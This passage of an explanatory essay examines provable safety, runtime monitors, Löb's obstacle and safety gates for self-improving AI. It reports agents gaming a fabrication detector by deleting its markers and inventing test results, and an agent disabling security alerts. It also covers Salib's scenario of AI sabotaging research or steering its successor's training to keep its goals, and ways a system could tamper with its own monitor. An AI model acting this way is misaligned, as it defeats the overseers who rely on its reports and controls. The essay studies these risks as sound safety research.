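The conclusion does hold under other modification rules. Suppose that a program is safe if it gives an answer for input 0, and that the successor treats input 0 as its parent treated input 1. Knowing that the parent is safe then provides no information about whether the successor is, and no algorithm can determine this for every parent. But some rules allow lasting change and always preserve safety. For example, the system could be allowed to rewrite the cat network in any way, as long as the rewriting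 always finishes and the clip function, with its extra line, stays attached at the end. Every successor would then produce a number between 0 and 1. Gumbau Mezquita allows for such restricted rules, but considers them to limit the system's freedom to improve itself.

He also proves that any verifier that sees a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs will approve some system that misbehaves on all the others. This result limits testing but doesn't apply to proofs, because a proof can use the program's code. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even if finding it took great ingenuity, so his claim elsewhere in the paper that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises doesn't follow. Löb's theorem creates a separate difficulty when a system has to trust the proofs of a successor that reasons the way it does.

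### Accepting only what comes with a proof

Developers can give up completeness and keep soundness and speed. In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it meets the specification. A small checker verifies each step of the proof and rejects the program if any step fails or the proof is missing. It will reject some safe programs. To make this less of a burden, Melo and colleagues suggest starting with components that have the desired property and combining them only through operations known to preserve it. Developers could build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof, but the method doesn't cover systems built differently.

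In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose applying mathematical proof to powerful AI because they want assurance that it will be safe, not just a good outcome. They call proof the only path that guarantees safe control. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore demand a safety proof for each action a system recommends, even if they don't understand the system.

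In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a general form of this programme. A guaranteed safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces checkable evidence that the system satisfies the specification, provided the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it does, or an estimate of that limit that converges as the verifier gets more computing power.

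A car can illustrate how the components fit together. The specification might be that the car never hits a stationary obstacle ahead. The world model might say that its brakes always slow it by at least b metres per second every second, and that its sensors measure distance correctly. A car travelling at speed v then stops within this distance:

v² / (2b)

The verifier has to show that the car always brakes before the clear road ahead becomes shorter than its stopping distance. With a braking deceleration b of 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 33 metres to stop. The proof covers every obstacle, driver's mistake and street that satisfies the model, including streets nobody has built yet.

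Dalrymple and colleagues think that such an approach is necessary because testing works only if deployment resembles the tests. They advise developers to assume that distribution shift will occur, since powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but with a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

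### When the world differs from the model

On an icy road, the brakes may slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 200 metres to stop. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a car whose brakes work better. If m is the share of uses in which the world departs from the model, a system that meets its specification whenever the model is right has a failure rate of at most m. Testing could not give a bound below w, the share of uses outside the tested conditions. Proof helps when m is much smaller than w, which is possible because one assumption about the brakes can cover countless roads that nobody tested. But for conditions that do not exist yet, m is as hard to estimate as w.

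Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models that include all relevant effects of the system and, where feasible, overestimate the danger. The car's designers could assume icy roads everywhere and make the car always keep 200 metres clear. The proof would then hold in winter, but the car would be almost useless in town. This precaution works only for dangers the designers have thought of. A novel situation is often one that the model omits, such as a collapsed bridge, which leaves no obstacle to detect.

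*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) supports this objection with the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the code would not make the onboard software fail. They had no such guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer's transistors would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the total failure risk to software, so even perfect verification of the code would leave about 80% of the risk.

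Dickson argues that the most serious AI threats are too complicated to model. Proving that a strand of DNA is harmless, for example, might require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting state, and a map of just one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk on FAR.AI's website, makes a similar complaint and estimates that proofs of this kind would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

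Dickson also doubts that outsiders could check such proofs easily. Someone who receives a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to know that their machine matches the one the proof describes, down to the wiring. Someone using a chatbot on the internet cannot even see the machine it runs on. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will soon help model the world, which he thinks is harder.

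A reader replied that Dickson attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one advocates of provable safety have made. Those advocates have suggested DNA synthesisers that provably cannot produce certain listed pathogens, and computer chips with a provable time limit or off switch. Neither requires simulating the human body, but the guarantee for the synthesisers would not cover a new pathogen, because it would not be on the list.

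In the discussion of Dickson's essay on LessWrong, Omohundro answered that the halting problem is irrelevant because engineers can design systems to be verifiable and don't have to verify arbitrary software. He wants to protect infrastructure by proving, for example, that attackers of a specified kind cannot extract a cryptographic key. Another participant accepted that code can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But he asked how anyone would specify that a program must not trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of ordinary requests. The proof would have to cover every way the rest of the world can break. An AI system that looks for flaws in other people's computers poses this problem.

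### How large a neural network can be verified

Even with a good model and specification, someone has to prove that the network meets the specification. Many verification tools work with ranges instead of single inputs. Suppose a unit in a network computes max(0, 2a − b), and both a and b lie between 0 and 1. Then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The tool passes this range to the next layer and repeats the process through the last layer. If the final range contains no forbidden output, the tool has proved that no input in the starting range can produce one.

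These ranges often become too wide. If the network later subtracts a from itself, the true answer is 0, but simple range arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. The tool can reduce the error by considering two cases for each unit, one where it is active and one where it outputs zero. With 300 such units, there are up to 2^300 combinations (about 2 × 10^90). Good tools rule out most of these without checking each one, but the difficulty still tends to grow quickly with the size of the network and the range of inputs.

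VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, illustrates the trade-off between the size of a network and the properties that tools are asked to prove about it. One benchmark uses small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, with 300 hidden units each. Their properties have a clear meaning in flight. For example, the score for "no conflict" must stay below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Another benchmark uses a much larger network, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tools have to show that small changes to a given picture, in some cases to a single pixel value, do not change its classification. Both benchmarks were still in the competition in 2025.

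Proofs about language models are difficult partly because of scale. Some openly available models have about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Nobody has a formula for "does not help with a cyberattack", whereas "the classification stays the same" is easy to write as one. Proofs that a picture's classification is stable also cover only pictures close to that one, so they guarantee little about an unfamiliar picture.

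### Runtime assurance

Aviation engineers use a method called runtime assurance, which requires no proof about the complicated component. A small, verified monitor checks what the unverified component is about to do. If the next command could put the aircraft in a state it might not recover from, the monitor switches control to a simple, verified recovery routine. The F-16 fighter has had such a system since 2014, with the pilot as the unverified component. If the predicted flight path would hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

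The same car shows why this works. A state is safe if the clear road ahead is at least v²/(2b). Suppose a learned driver sends a command every tenth of a second and can accelerate the car by at most 3 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, full acceleration for a tenth of a second moves the car about 2 metres and raises its speed to 20.3, after which it needs about 34.3 metres to stop. The monitor therefore allows full acceleration only with at least 36.4 metres of clear road, and otherwise checks a gentler command or brakes. From a safe state, every permitted command leads to another safe state, and so does braking. By induction, a car that starts in a safe state stays safe for the whole journey.

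This proof relies on only one assumption about the learned driver, its top acceleration. The driver could be badly trained, hostile or new, and the car would still not hit a stationary obstacle as long as the brakes and sensors match the model. The monitor only has to detect danger, so it does not need to identify unfamiliar inputs as a novelty detector does. This is a considerable advantage for self-improving AI, because one proof covers every successor that can act only through the monitor.

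The guarantee depends on engineers listing the unsafe states beforehand. They can do this for an aircraft hitting the ground because they know what a crash is and can calculate how to pull out of a dive. A monitor for an AI agent might block all internet connections and let the agent write files in only one folder. The monitor would provably enforce both rules, but the agent could still leave a program in that folder that does damage when an employee runs it elsewhere. The OpenAI agent that disabled security alerts would also have satisfied both rules.

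Melo and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a filter that checks each of a model's outputs and replaces any that fail. The filter works for any model that always halts. But if a developer runs the model in a loop to act as an agent, the guarantee for single outputs doesn't cover the whole sequence. For example, a filter that blocks payments above £1,000 would allow a hundred payments of £900. Engineers can add a limit on the total if they foresee the problem. Melo and colleagues also propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. This makes the agent's behaviour decidable in principle, but it doesn't make that behaviour safe.

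Like any fallback, the monitor must also be protected from interference by the system it monitors. The car's learned driver cannot edit the braking formula, but an AI system that writes software for its developer might be able to edit its own monitor, supply false sensor readings or exploit a flaw in their shared hardware. The proof assumes that none of this happens. Developers can support that assumption by running the monitor on a separate machine with its own sensors. Advocates of provable safety have proposed sensors that erase their cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with them. Such a sensor provably responds to the kinds of tampering its designers modelled, but a more capable successor to the AI system may find another kind.

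## Whether a guarantee survives self-modification

A proof that one generation is safe covers the next only if a further argument shows that the modification preserves safety. The mathematical induction described earlier requires that the first generation be safe and that every safe generation accept only safe successors. The second condition is harder to establish because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, whereas developers can study the first generation directly.

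The induction works only if "safe" means both following the rules and judging successors correctly. A generation could follow every rule in its own work and still approve a successor that breaks them. Correct judgment is fairly easy to ensure with a gate that no generation can alter, such as the clip function in the cat network. It becomes hard to ensure when the system also improves the part of itself that judges successors.

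### Gödel machines

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. His Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One does the machine's ordinary work, and the other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, all of the machine's own code and a utility function that scores outcomes. When the search finds a proof that switching now to a particular new program gives a higher expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search, the machine makes the switch.

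The machine compares each rewrite with further searching, which prevents hasty changes. If a good rewrite would block a better one, the value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding the better one. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available in this sense, provided the axioms are true.

The machine rewrites its code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. It may be able to prove this for a faster sorting routine that provably returns the same lists as the old one, since the change saves time and loses nothing. Most improvements to AI don't allow such a proof. For example, nobody can write down axioms from which it follows that a new training method will make a language model better at biology, so the machine would not adopt the method. Even when there is a proof, it shows that a rewrite increases utility, not that it is safe.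 If the utility function omits some harm, the machine can prove that a rewrite is beneficial even though it causes that harm.

When the new program also decides what to do by proving theorems, the machine has the further difficulty of establishing that it can trust those proofs.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose a parent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The parent cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, because a parent that could work them all out would hardly need the successor. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean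 Reflection*, a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examine how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. The parent needs a general argument:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

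The parent can confirm the successor's rule by reading its code. The parent also has to prove, within T, that T's proofs are correct. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out such a proof, even though the parent has relied on T all along.

Let T ⊢ φ mean that T proves the statement φ. A system that includes basic arithmetic can also talk about its own proofs by coding them as numbers, so let □φ be the statement, within T, that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is:

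If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ. The derivation uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ.
- T proves that □(φ → χ) and □φ together imply □χ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also needs a self-referential sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "□ψ → φ", meaning "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel's techniques supply such a sentence for any φ. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

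1. By the choice of ψ, T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ).
2. T therefore proves that this implication is provable, and distributing the box over it gives □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Since □ψ implies □□ψ, T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Combining this with the supposition □φ → φ, T proves □ψ → φ.
5. The sentence □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ and hence also □ψ.
6. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

The parent needed T to prove, for every possible action, "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones, so a gate based on T would approve everything. A system that is useful as a gate therefore cannot supply the proof, and the parent cannot accept the successor on these grounds, even if the successor would be safe.

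Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* points out that the difficulty applies even to an agent that never modifies itself. Tomorrow's version of the agent is also a successor, so if the agent cannot formally trust its own reasoning, it is unclear why it should consider its own continued existence valuable.

The theorem rules out one general argument for trusting whatever the successor proves. The parent can still prove that a particular action is safe, or that the successor can act only through a verified monitor. People with other grounds for believing in T can also approve the successor, because they aren't confined to reasoning within T. Current language models don't choose their actions by proving theorems, so in their case the result is mostly a warning against arguing that a successor's judgement must be reliable because it works like its parent's.

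### Ways round the obstacle, and their costs

One approach gives each successor a weaker proof system than its parent. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. A parent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ includes the axiom that whatever T₄ proves is true. But the fifth descendant uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor like itself. Developers could start at T₁₀₀₀, but they would have to fix the number of generations beforehand, and each generation would be able to prove less than its parent. *a simple model of the loebstacle* examines the alternative, in which a sequence of agents all use the same arithmetic and choose between continuing, quitting and exploding. A sensible sequence should continue indefinitely, but the analysis begins with a case in which self-trust fails.

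Agents that can trust an endless line of successors can run into the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time. It can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. The successor reasons the same way, and no generation ever presses it. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* names two constructions, model polymorphism and the consistency waterfall, that avoid both this paradox and Löb's obstacle, but does not treat either as the final answer. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented support for model polymorphism in HOL4, a program that checks proofs. Their work relies on a large-cardinal assumption, which is that there is an infinite set so large that standard set theory cannot prove it exists. Trust in the successors then depends on an axiom accepted without proof.

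Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences. These logics underlie most models of agency in game theory and computer science. The paper offers two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency. Any such logic has to give up self-referential sentences, the assumption that an agent's knowledge is true and its beliefs consistent, or one of the three facts about provability.

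A parent system can also restrict what its successor does. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that the problem becomes much easier if the successor may think but not act. The parent then only has to accept the successor's judgement on one proposed action at a time, rather than affirm that all its judgements are correct. The drawback is that the slower, less capable parent still controls every action.

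In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin proposes that every self-modification carry a proof, which a small trusted gate then checks. This applies the idea of proof-carrying code to a system that rewrites itself. It avoids Löb's obstacle because the gate checks each proof separately and doesn't need to certify all future proofs as sound. But the system must not modify the gate or the specification, and people have to establish by other means that both are correct.

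Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this in 2013, though he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. This brings the theory closer to real AI, which works with uncertain evidence, but an agent that expects its successor to do well has not proved that it will. The guarantee is only as good as the agent's probabilities, which may have little evidence behind them in untested conditions.

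### When an agent keeps its goals

An agent might preserve its goals without any proof about its successor, simply because changing them would be a bad way to achieve them. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues at the Australian National University tested this idea mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their agents can change their own utility functions, and the outcome depends on how they value the future:

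- An agent that scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time has a reason to adopt one that gives full marks for anything.
- An agent that uses its current utility function, but ignores how a change of goals would alter its later behaviour, may change its goals by accident.
- An agent that uses its current utility function and foresees how its changed self would behave has no reason to make a harmful change.

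Suppose a cleaning robot could replace its goal with counting carpet threads. It would rate the change highly if it judged the future by the new goal, but would reject it if it judged the future by cleanliness and predicted that it would stop cleaning.

Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for agents of this last kind, and they assumed perfect rationality. "Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's current goal. An agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin would also preserve that mistaken goal, and would have a reason to resist developers who tried to correct it. Goal preservation therefore helps with the induction only if the first generation has the right goal.

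Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak dropped the assumption of perfect rationality in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2021) and considered four flaws an agent may have. Self-modification does not make the misalignment grow over time if the agent has slightly wrong values, an inaccurate model of its environment or the wrong rate for discounting the future. But if the agent sometimes chooses actions slightly worse than the best available, the misalignment can grow exponentially.

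When an agent discounts the future, a small tolerance for error can allow large losses later. Suppose an agent values a loss one step in the future at 90% of the same loss now, and tolerates errors that lose up to 0.01 in present value. It would accept a modification that causes a loss of 0.1 after 22 steps, because that loss is worth only about 0.0098 today. After 44 steps, the tolerated loss is about 1, a hundred times the original allowance. Any real AI system makes such errors, so the reassuring theorem about perfect agents gives little assurance over a long chain of generations.

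### Gates that make mistakes

Most gates that developers could build today compute some scores for a proposed change and accept it if the scores look good, without proving that the change is safe. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks how many improvements such a gate can let through if the total risk has to stay within a budget. The gate's false acceptance rate, δ, is the probability that it accepts an unsafe change, and its true positive rate, TPR, is the probability that it accepts a safe one.

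When safe and unsafe changes can produce the same scores, a very low δ forces a low TPR. Let A be the set of scores the gate accepts, and let L be the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a score is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. Let 1_A equal 1 for accepted scores and 0 for all others. If E is the average over unsafe changes, then δ = E[1_A], and weighting by L converts this into the rate for safe changes:

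TPR = E[L × 1_A]

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, gives for any number α above 1:

E[L × 1_A] ≤ (E[L^α])^(1/α) × (E[1_A])^(1 − 1/α)

Writing C for the first factor and β for 1 − 1/α, this becomes:

TPR ≤ C × δ^β

C depends on how much the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap, but not on the gate's threshold. If the scores follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, choosing α = 2 gives C ≈ 1.65 and β = 0.5. A gate that accepts only one unsafe change in a million can then accept at most 0.165% of the safe ones. The best possible gate accepts about 0.009%, considerably less than this bound.

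Over an endless series of proposals, the total risk stays finite only if the allowance δ keeps shrinking. Suppose the nth proposal has an allowance proportional to 1/n². With α = 3, and therefore β = 2/3, the inequality limits the nth true positive rate to a constant multiple of 1/n^(4/3). These limits have a finite sum, so the gate accepts only finitely many improvements on average and the system practically stops improving. The same happens for any allowance proportional to 1/n^p with p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges an exception for allowances that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), under which an ideal gate could in principle accept improvements indefinitely.

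Nobody needs to run a system forever to encounter the trade-off. For N proposals, a risk budget B (the sum of all the δs) and bell curves separated by Δ standard deviations, the most that any such gate can accept on average is:

U = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With a million proposals, a separation of 1 and a budget of 1, each proposal has an allowance of one in a million. Φ⁻¹ of that allowance is about −4.75. Adding the separation gives about −3.75, and Φ of that is about 0.000087, so the gate can accept at most about 87 safe changes out of a million.

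A budget of 1 is generous, because it would let the gate accept one unsafe proposal on average if all million were unsafe. With a budget of 0.01, which is closer to the 1% total risk in the earlier example of 100 generations, each allowance falls to one in 100 million. The same calculation then goes from −5.61 to −4.61 and gives a ceiling of about 2.

| Proposals | Ceiling with a budget of 1 | Ceiling with a budget of 0.01 |
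|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 2.0 |

These ceilings are for the case where every proposal is safe, so the real numbers would be lower. Scrivens compares the 87 with about 500,000 for a gate that verifies changes, but the second figure is based on an assumption that the gate recognises half of them.

### How far the ceiling applies

Scrivens is the sole author of this March 2026 preprint. The single-step inequality is standard, as Scrivens says, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Its relevance to real systems is less certain.

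The main results assume that the distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay the same. Scrivens says the ceiling for a finite number of proposals does not depend on this assumption, but its proof applies the same curve at every step. A self-improving system would alter the curve. Flaws in its later proposals might be harder to detect, which would lower the ceiling, or developers might find better ways to inspect the proposals, which would raise it.

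The result also depends heavily on the separation. With a separation of 4 instead of 1, the ceiling for a million proposals and a budget of 0.01 rises from 2 to about 53,000. In principle, a developer could reach 4 by combining 16 independent measurements, each with a separation of 1, because separation grows with the square root of their number. But measurements of an AI system tend to miss the same problems, and a system that recognises tests could defeat many of them at once. The theorem is therefore best read as a limit on what a gate can do with a given amount of information.

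In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested 18 gates on a small, 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. A gate trained once accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. None of the 18 gates combined bounded risk with continued improvement. But any gate with a constant false acceptance rate fails that standard by definition, so the experiments illustrate the theorem more than they test it.

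### Certainty by staying close

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts only small changes to a system already known to be safe. Suppose the robot's path always stays at least a distance m from any obstacle, and that changing the parameters by a distance d moves the path by at most L × d, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A change smaller than r = m/L then moves the path by less than m, so the robot cannot hit anything. The acceptable changes form a ball of radius r around the original parameters, so the gate only has to measure how far the new parameters are from the original ones.

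For the simulated robot, m was 0.326 and L about 44.6, which gives a radius of about 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. But Scrivens had made these changes about 30 times smaller than those in the main experiments. Changes of the original size would typically have been about 21 times the radius, so the gate would have rejected nearly all of them. Optimising within a single ball improved performance by only 2.95%. The guarantee therefore excludes large modifications, and it also excludes new surroundings because it covers only a fixed list of starting points and targets.

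Scrivens concludes that safety gates should verify changes rather than classify them. But the ball is also a classifier, since it sorts changes into accepted and rejected. It avoids the ceiling because it contains no unsafe changes, whereas the theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap everywhere. Its advantage comes from knowing a region where every change is safe, and developers lack that knowledge for a substantially new system.

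Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, by changing 147,456 added parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity on held-out text stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. The reported true positive rate of 0.352 matches 50 out of the 142 safe changes, so it depends on how many changes Scrivens chose to test on each side rather than on which changes real training would propose. By the rule of three, 50 trials without a failure are, on their own, consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

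The claim of zero false acceptances for GPT-2 holds only if the Lipschitz constant is a true upper limit. Scrivens estimated it from sampled changes and multiplied the result by five for safety. The formula would then give the ball of accepted changes a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. All eight unsafe changes lay more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the centre. If any lay within 97, the estimated constant was too low. Scrivens also derived a limit for such models mathematically, but with that limit only about 3.5 training steps would fit inside the ball for GPT-2. A model could also pass this perplexity check and still help with a cyberattack.

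To move the model beyond the ball, a developer can verify it again near the edge and draw a new ball there. Scrivens did this 42 times while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model moved 234 times the radius of a single ball in 200 steps with no detected violation, though the Lipschitz constants were again estimates. Each new ball needs a fresh safety check, and Scrivens states that the experiment does not show that the check was adequate. A stricter check with 50 prompts caught 20 violations that a simpler one had missed. For a self-improving system, each new ball therefore requires testing a changed model in conditions that may be new.

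### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

An AI that cannot verify its successor may have a reason not to build one. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that improved AI would threaten the AI that creates it in the same way advanced AI threatens people. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

Salib imagines an AI that is rewarded for producing paper clips but has learned to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. It does better by the reward, but it now competes with its parent for the world's metal. The parent can copy its reward function but not its learned goal, which is spread across billions of parameters that it cannot interpret. Even exact copies would compete with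 the original if the goal is "metal that I bend".

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise this risk, improve itself and align its successors. Salib expects an AI to gain these abilities in that order because most people can understand the risk, a few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. AI at roughly human level would then pause until it could align its successors, which would give people time to solve alignment first. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, AI might improve itself without pausing, but people would probably solve alignment soon too.

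Salib's argument covers only systems that pursue their own goals and foresee what a successor would do, much like the careful agents in Everitt's analysis. It excludes narrow AI tools that people use to improve AI, which Salib calls a serious danger in their own right. In late 2026 people still direct the process of improving AI, and METR found that progress had accelerated. This doesn't refute Salib, who predicts a plateau only if AI systems get what they want, but the reluctance he predicts has not slowed the current process.

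Competition could also overcome AI systems' reluctance to improve themselves, as it may overcome reluctance among human developers. Salib replies that AI systems might coordinate better than people, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. They might even stop people from building better AI by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. This would hardly reassure a developer, since an AI that sabotages research to prevent a dangerous successor has already defeated the controls on itself.

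Refusing to build a successor may not protect an AI's goals either. If its developers are going to replace it within 40 days anyway, it might preserve more of its goals by helping to build the replacement. Under Salib's reasoning, it would then have a motive to influence its successor's training, where a hidden change could outlast the original AI.

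## When AI systems judge their own changes and successors

When a developer finishes a new model every 40 days, people have little time to examine each one. AI systems can examine far more in that time, so developers have a reason to give them more of the checking. An AI can test its own modifications, screen the data that will train its successor, or do the research meant to show that the successor is safe. Researchers have run experiments on each of these tasks, though mostly with small or narrow systems.

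### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it tests changes instead of proving that they help. The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a surrounding program that supplies instructions and tools. The language model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it rewrite its surrounding program based on its past failures. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

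After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, which uses real faults in open-source software, up from 20% for the original agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers also ran a baseline in which the original agent made all the modifications, and that version improved less. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain that a fixed procedure can also keep producing better agents, so only a comparison of this kind can show that the improved agents have become better at making improvements. They found no study of physical robots that included such a comparison.

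In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to fix a fault in which some agents claimed to have run tests with a tool and made up the results. The researchers scored each agent with a detector that relied on markers in the agent's records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the score no longer measured whether the agent made up results. The researchers discovered this because the archive recorded every change.

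An evaluation can be misleading even if the agent hasn't tampered with it. Luo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which coding agents improved on evaluations they could consult during development, then lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 when evaluators introduced hidden disturbances. Hidden tests help, but developers who keep using the same ones to choose between versions will gradually select versions that happen to suit those tests.

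### Losing safety through experience

Shao and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" in 2025 for harmful changes that arise from an agent's own learning. They examined agents that updated their models, memories, tools or workflows. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder initially refused 99.4% of a set of harmful programming requests. After it accumulated memories of its earlier work, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The underlying model had not changed.

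The agent's memories recorded what had worked, which usually meant completing a task rather than refusing it. Nobody had attacked the agent or given it harmful examples. Shao and colleagues found a similar problem in customer service, where agents whose memories linked refunds to high ratings offered refunds that customers hadn't asked for. Reminding the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules restored only some of the lost refusals.

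These percentages depend on the model, the memory system and the requests, so another agent could lose more or less safety. But they show that an agent can lose much of its safety training without any change to its model, so a gate that examines only new model versions would miss the loss.

### Checks that stop finding failures

A self-improving system usually repairs the failures that its checks detect, so the failures that remain are increasingly ones that the checks miss. *ReSkill* (2026) describes robots that revise their own skills in this way. Across ten tasks, average success rose from 30.0% to 86.2%. In the late stages of a tool-storage task, the robot succeeded in 176 of 202 attempts, but 24 of the 26 failures passed the checks on individual steps. Even a check that initially caught 90% of failures would miss nearly all the remaining ones once the system had repaired everything the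 check caught. The figure therefore shows that these checks can no longer guide improvement, but it is weak evidence of how good they were at the start.

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) looked for this kind of selection in self-improving agents whose programs carry their own checks, and found no sign that it explained the results. In one test, 16 programs failed under each of seven changes to their conditions, giving 112 failures. The programs' own checks missed 95% of them, and a general monitor missed 62%. Agents in an earlier study had repaired every program that failed under these changes, so the failures could be repaired if detected. Results varied between tasks. The checks missed 50% to 57% of failures in two Atari games, but few or none in the survival game Craftax, where there were at most 15 failures to find.

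A check can also become outdated because the system improves. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to grasp objects. At first it mostly misses, and a sensor that detects whether the object has left the table is good enough. Later it may lift every object but squeeze some hard enough to damage them, which the sensor cannot detect. In one study they review, successive versions of a robot's controller earned more and more reward in a fixed simulation while their success on real hardware fell, so anyone following only the simulated reward would have kept accepting worse controllers.

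Even a capable system wastes its effort if a check identifies the wrong cause of failure. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) reports that in 123 rounds of attempted improvement, an agent kept improving the wrong thing as long as its evaluator misidentified the cause. The study treats a task as a chain of steps, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If four steps work 98% of the time and a fifth works 50% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 46% of the time. Improving one of the good steps to 99.9% raises this to only 47%, whereas improving the weak step to 98% raises it to 90%.

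Ordinary programming errors can disable a check completely. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a system for detecting faked medical images tested each proposed change by comparing its performance with and without that change. A five-character mistake in the scoring code made every comparison a tie, and ties passed, so the system accepted every proposal for a full batch of runs. The main evaluation used different code and still reported normal scores. On another occasion, accepted changes reversed the detector's decisions. It then scored near zero with or without any further change, so the test could no longer distinguish good proposals from bad ones. In response, the developers made the system treat a test as unreliable if the unchanged version reproduces less than 70% of the predictions already known to be correct.

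### Checking the checker

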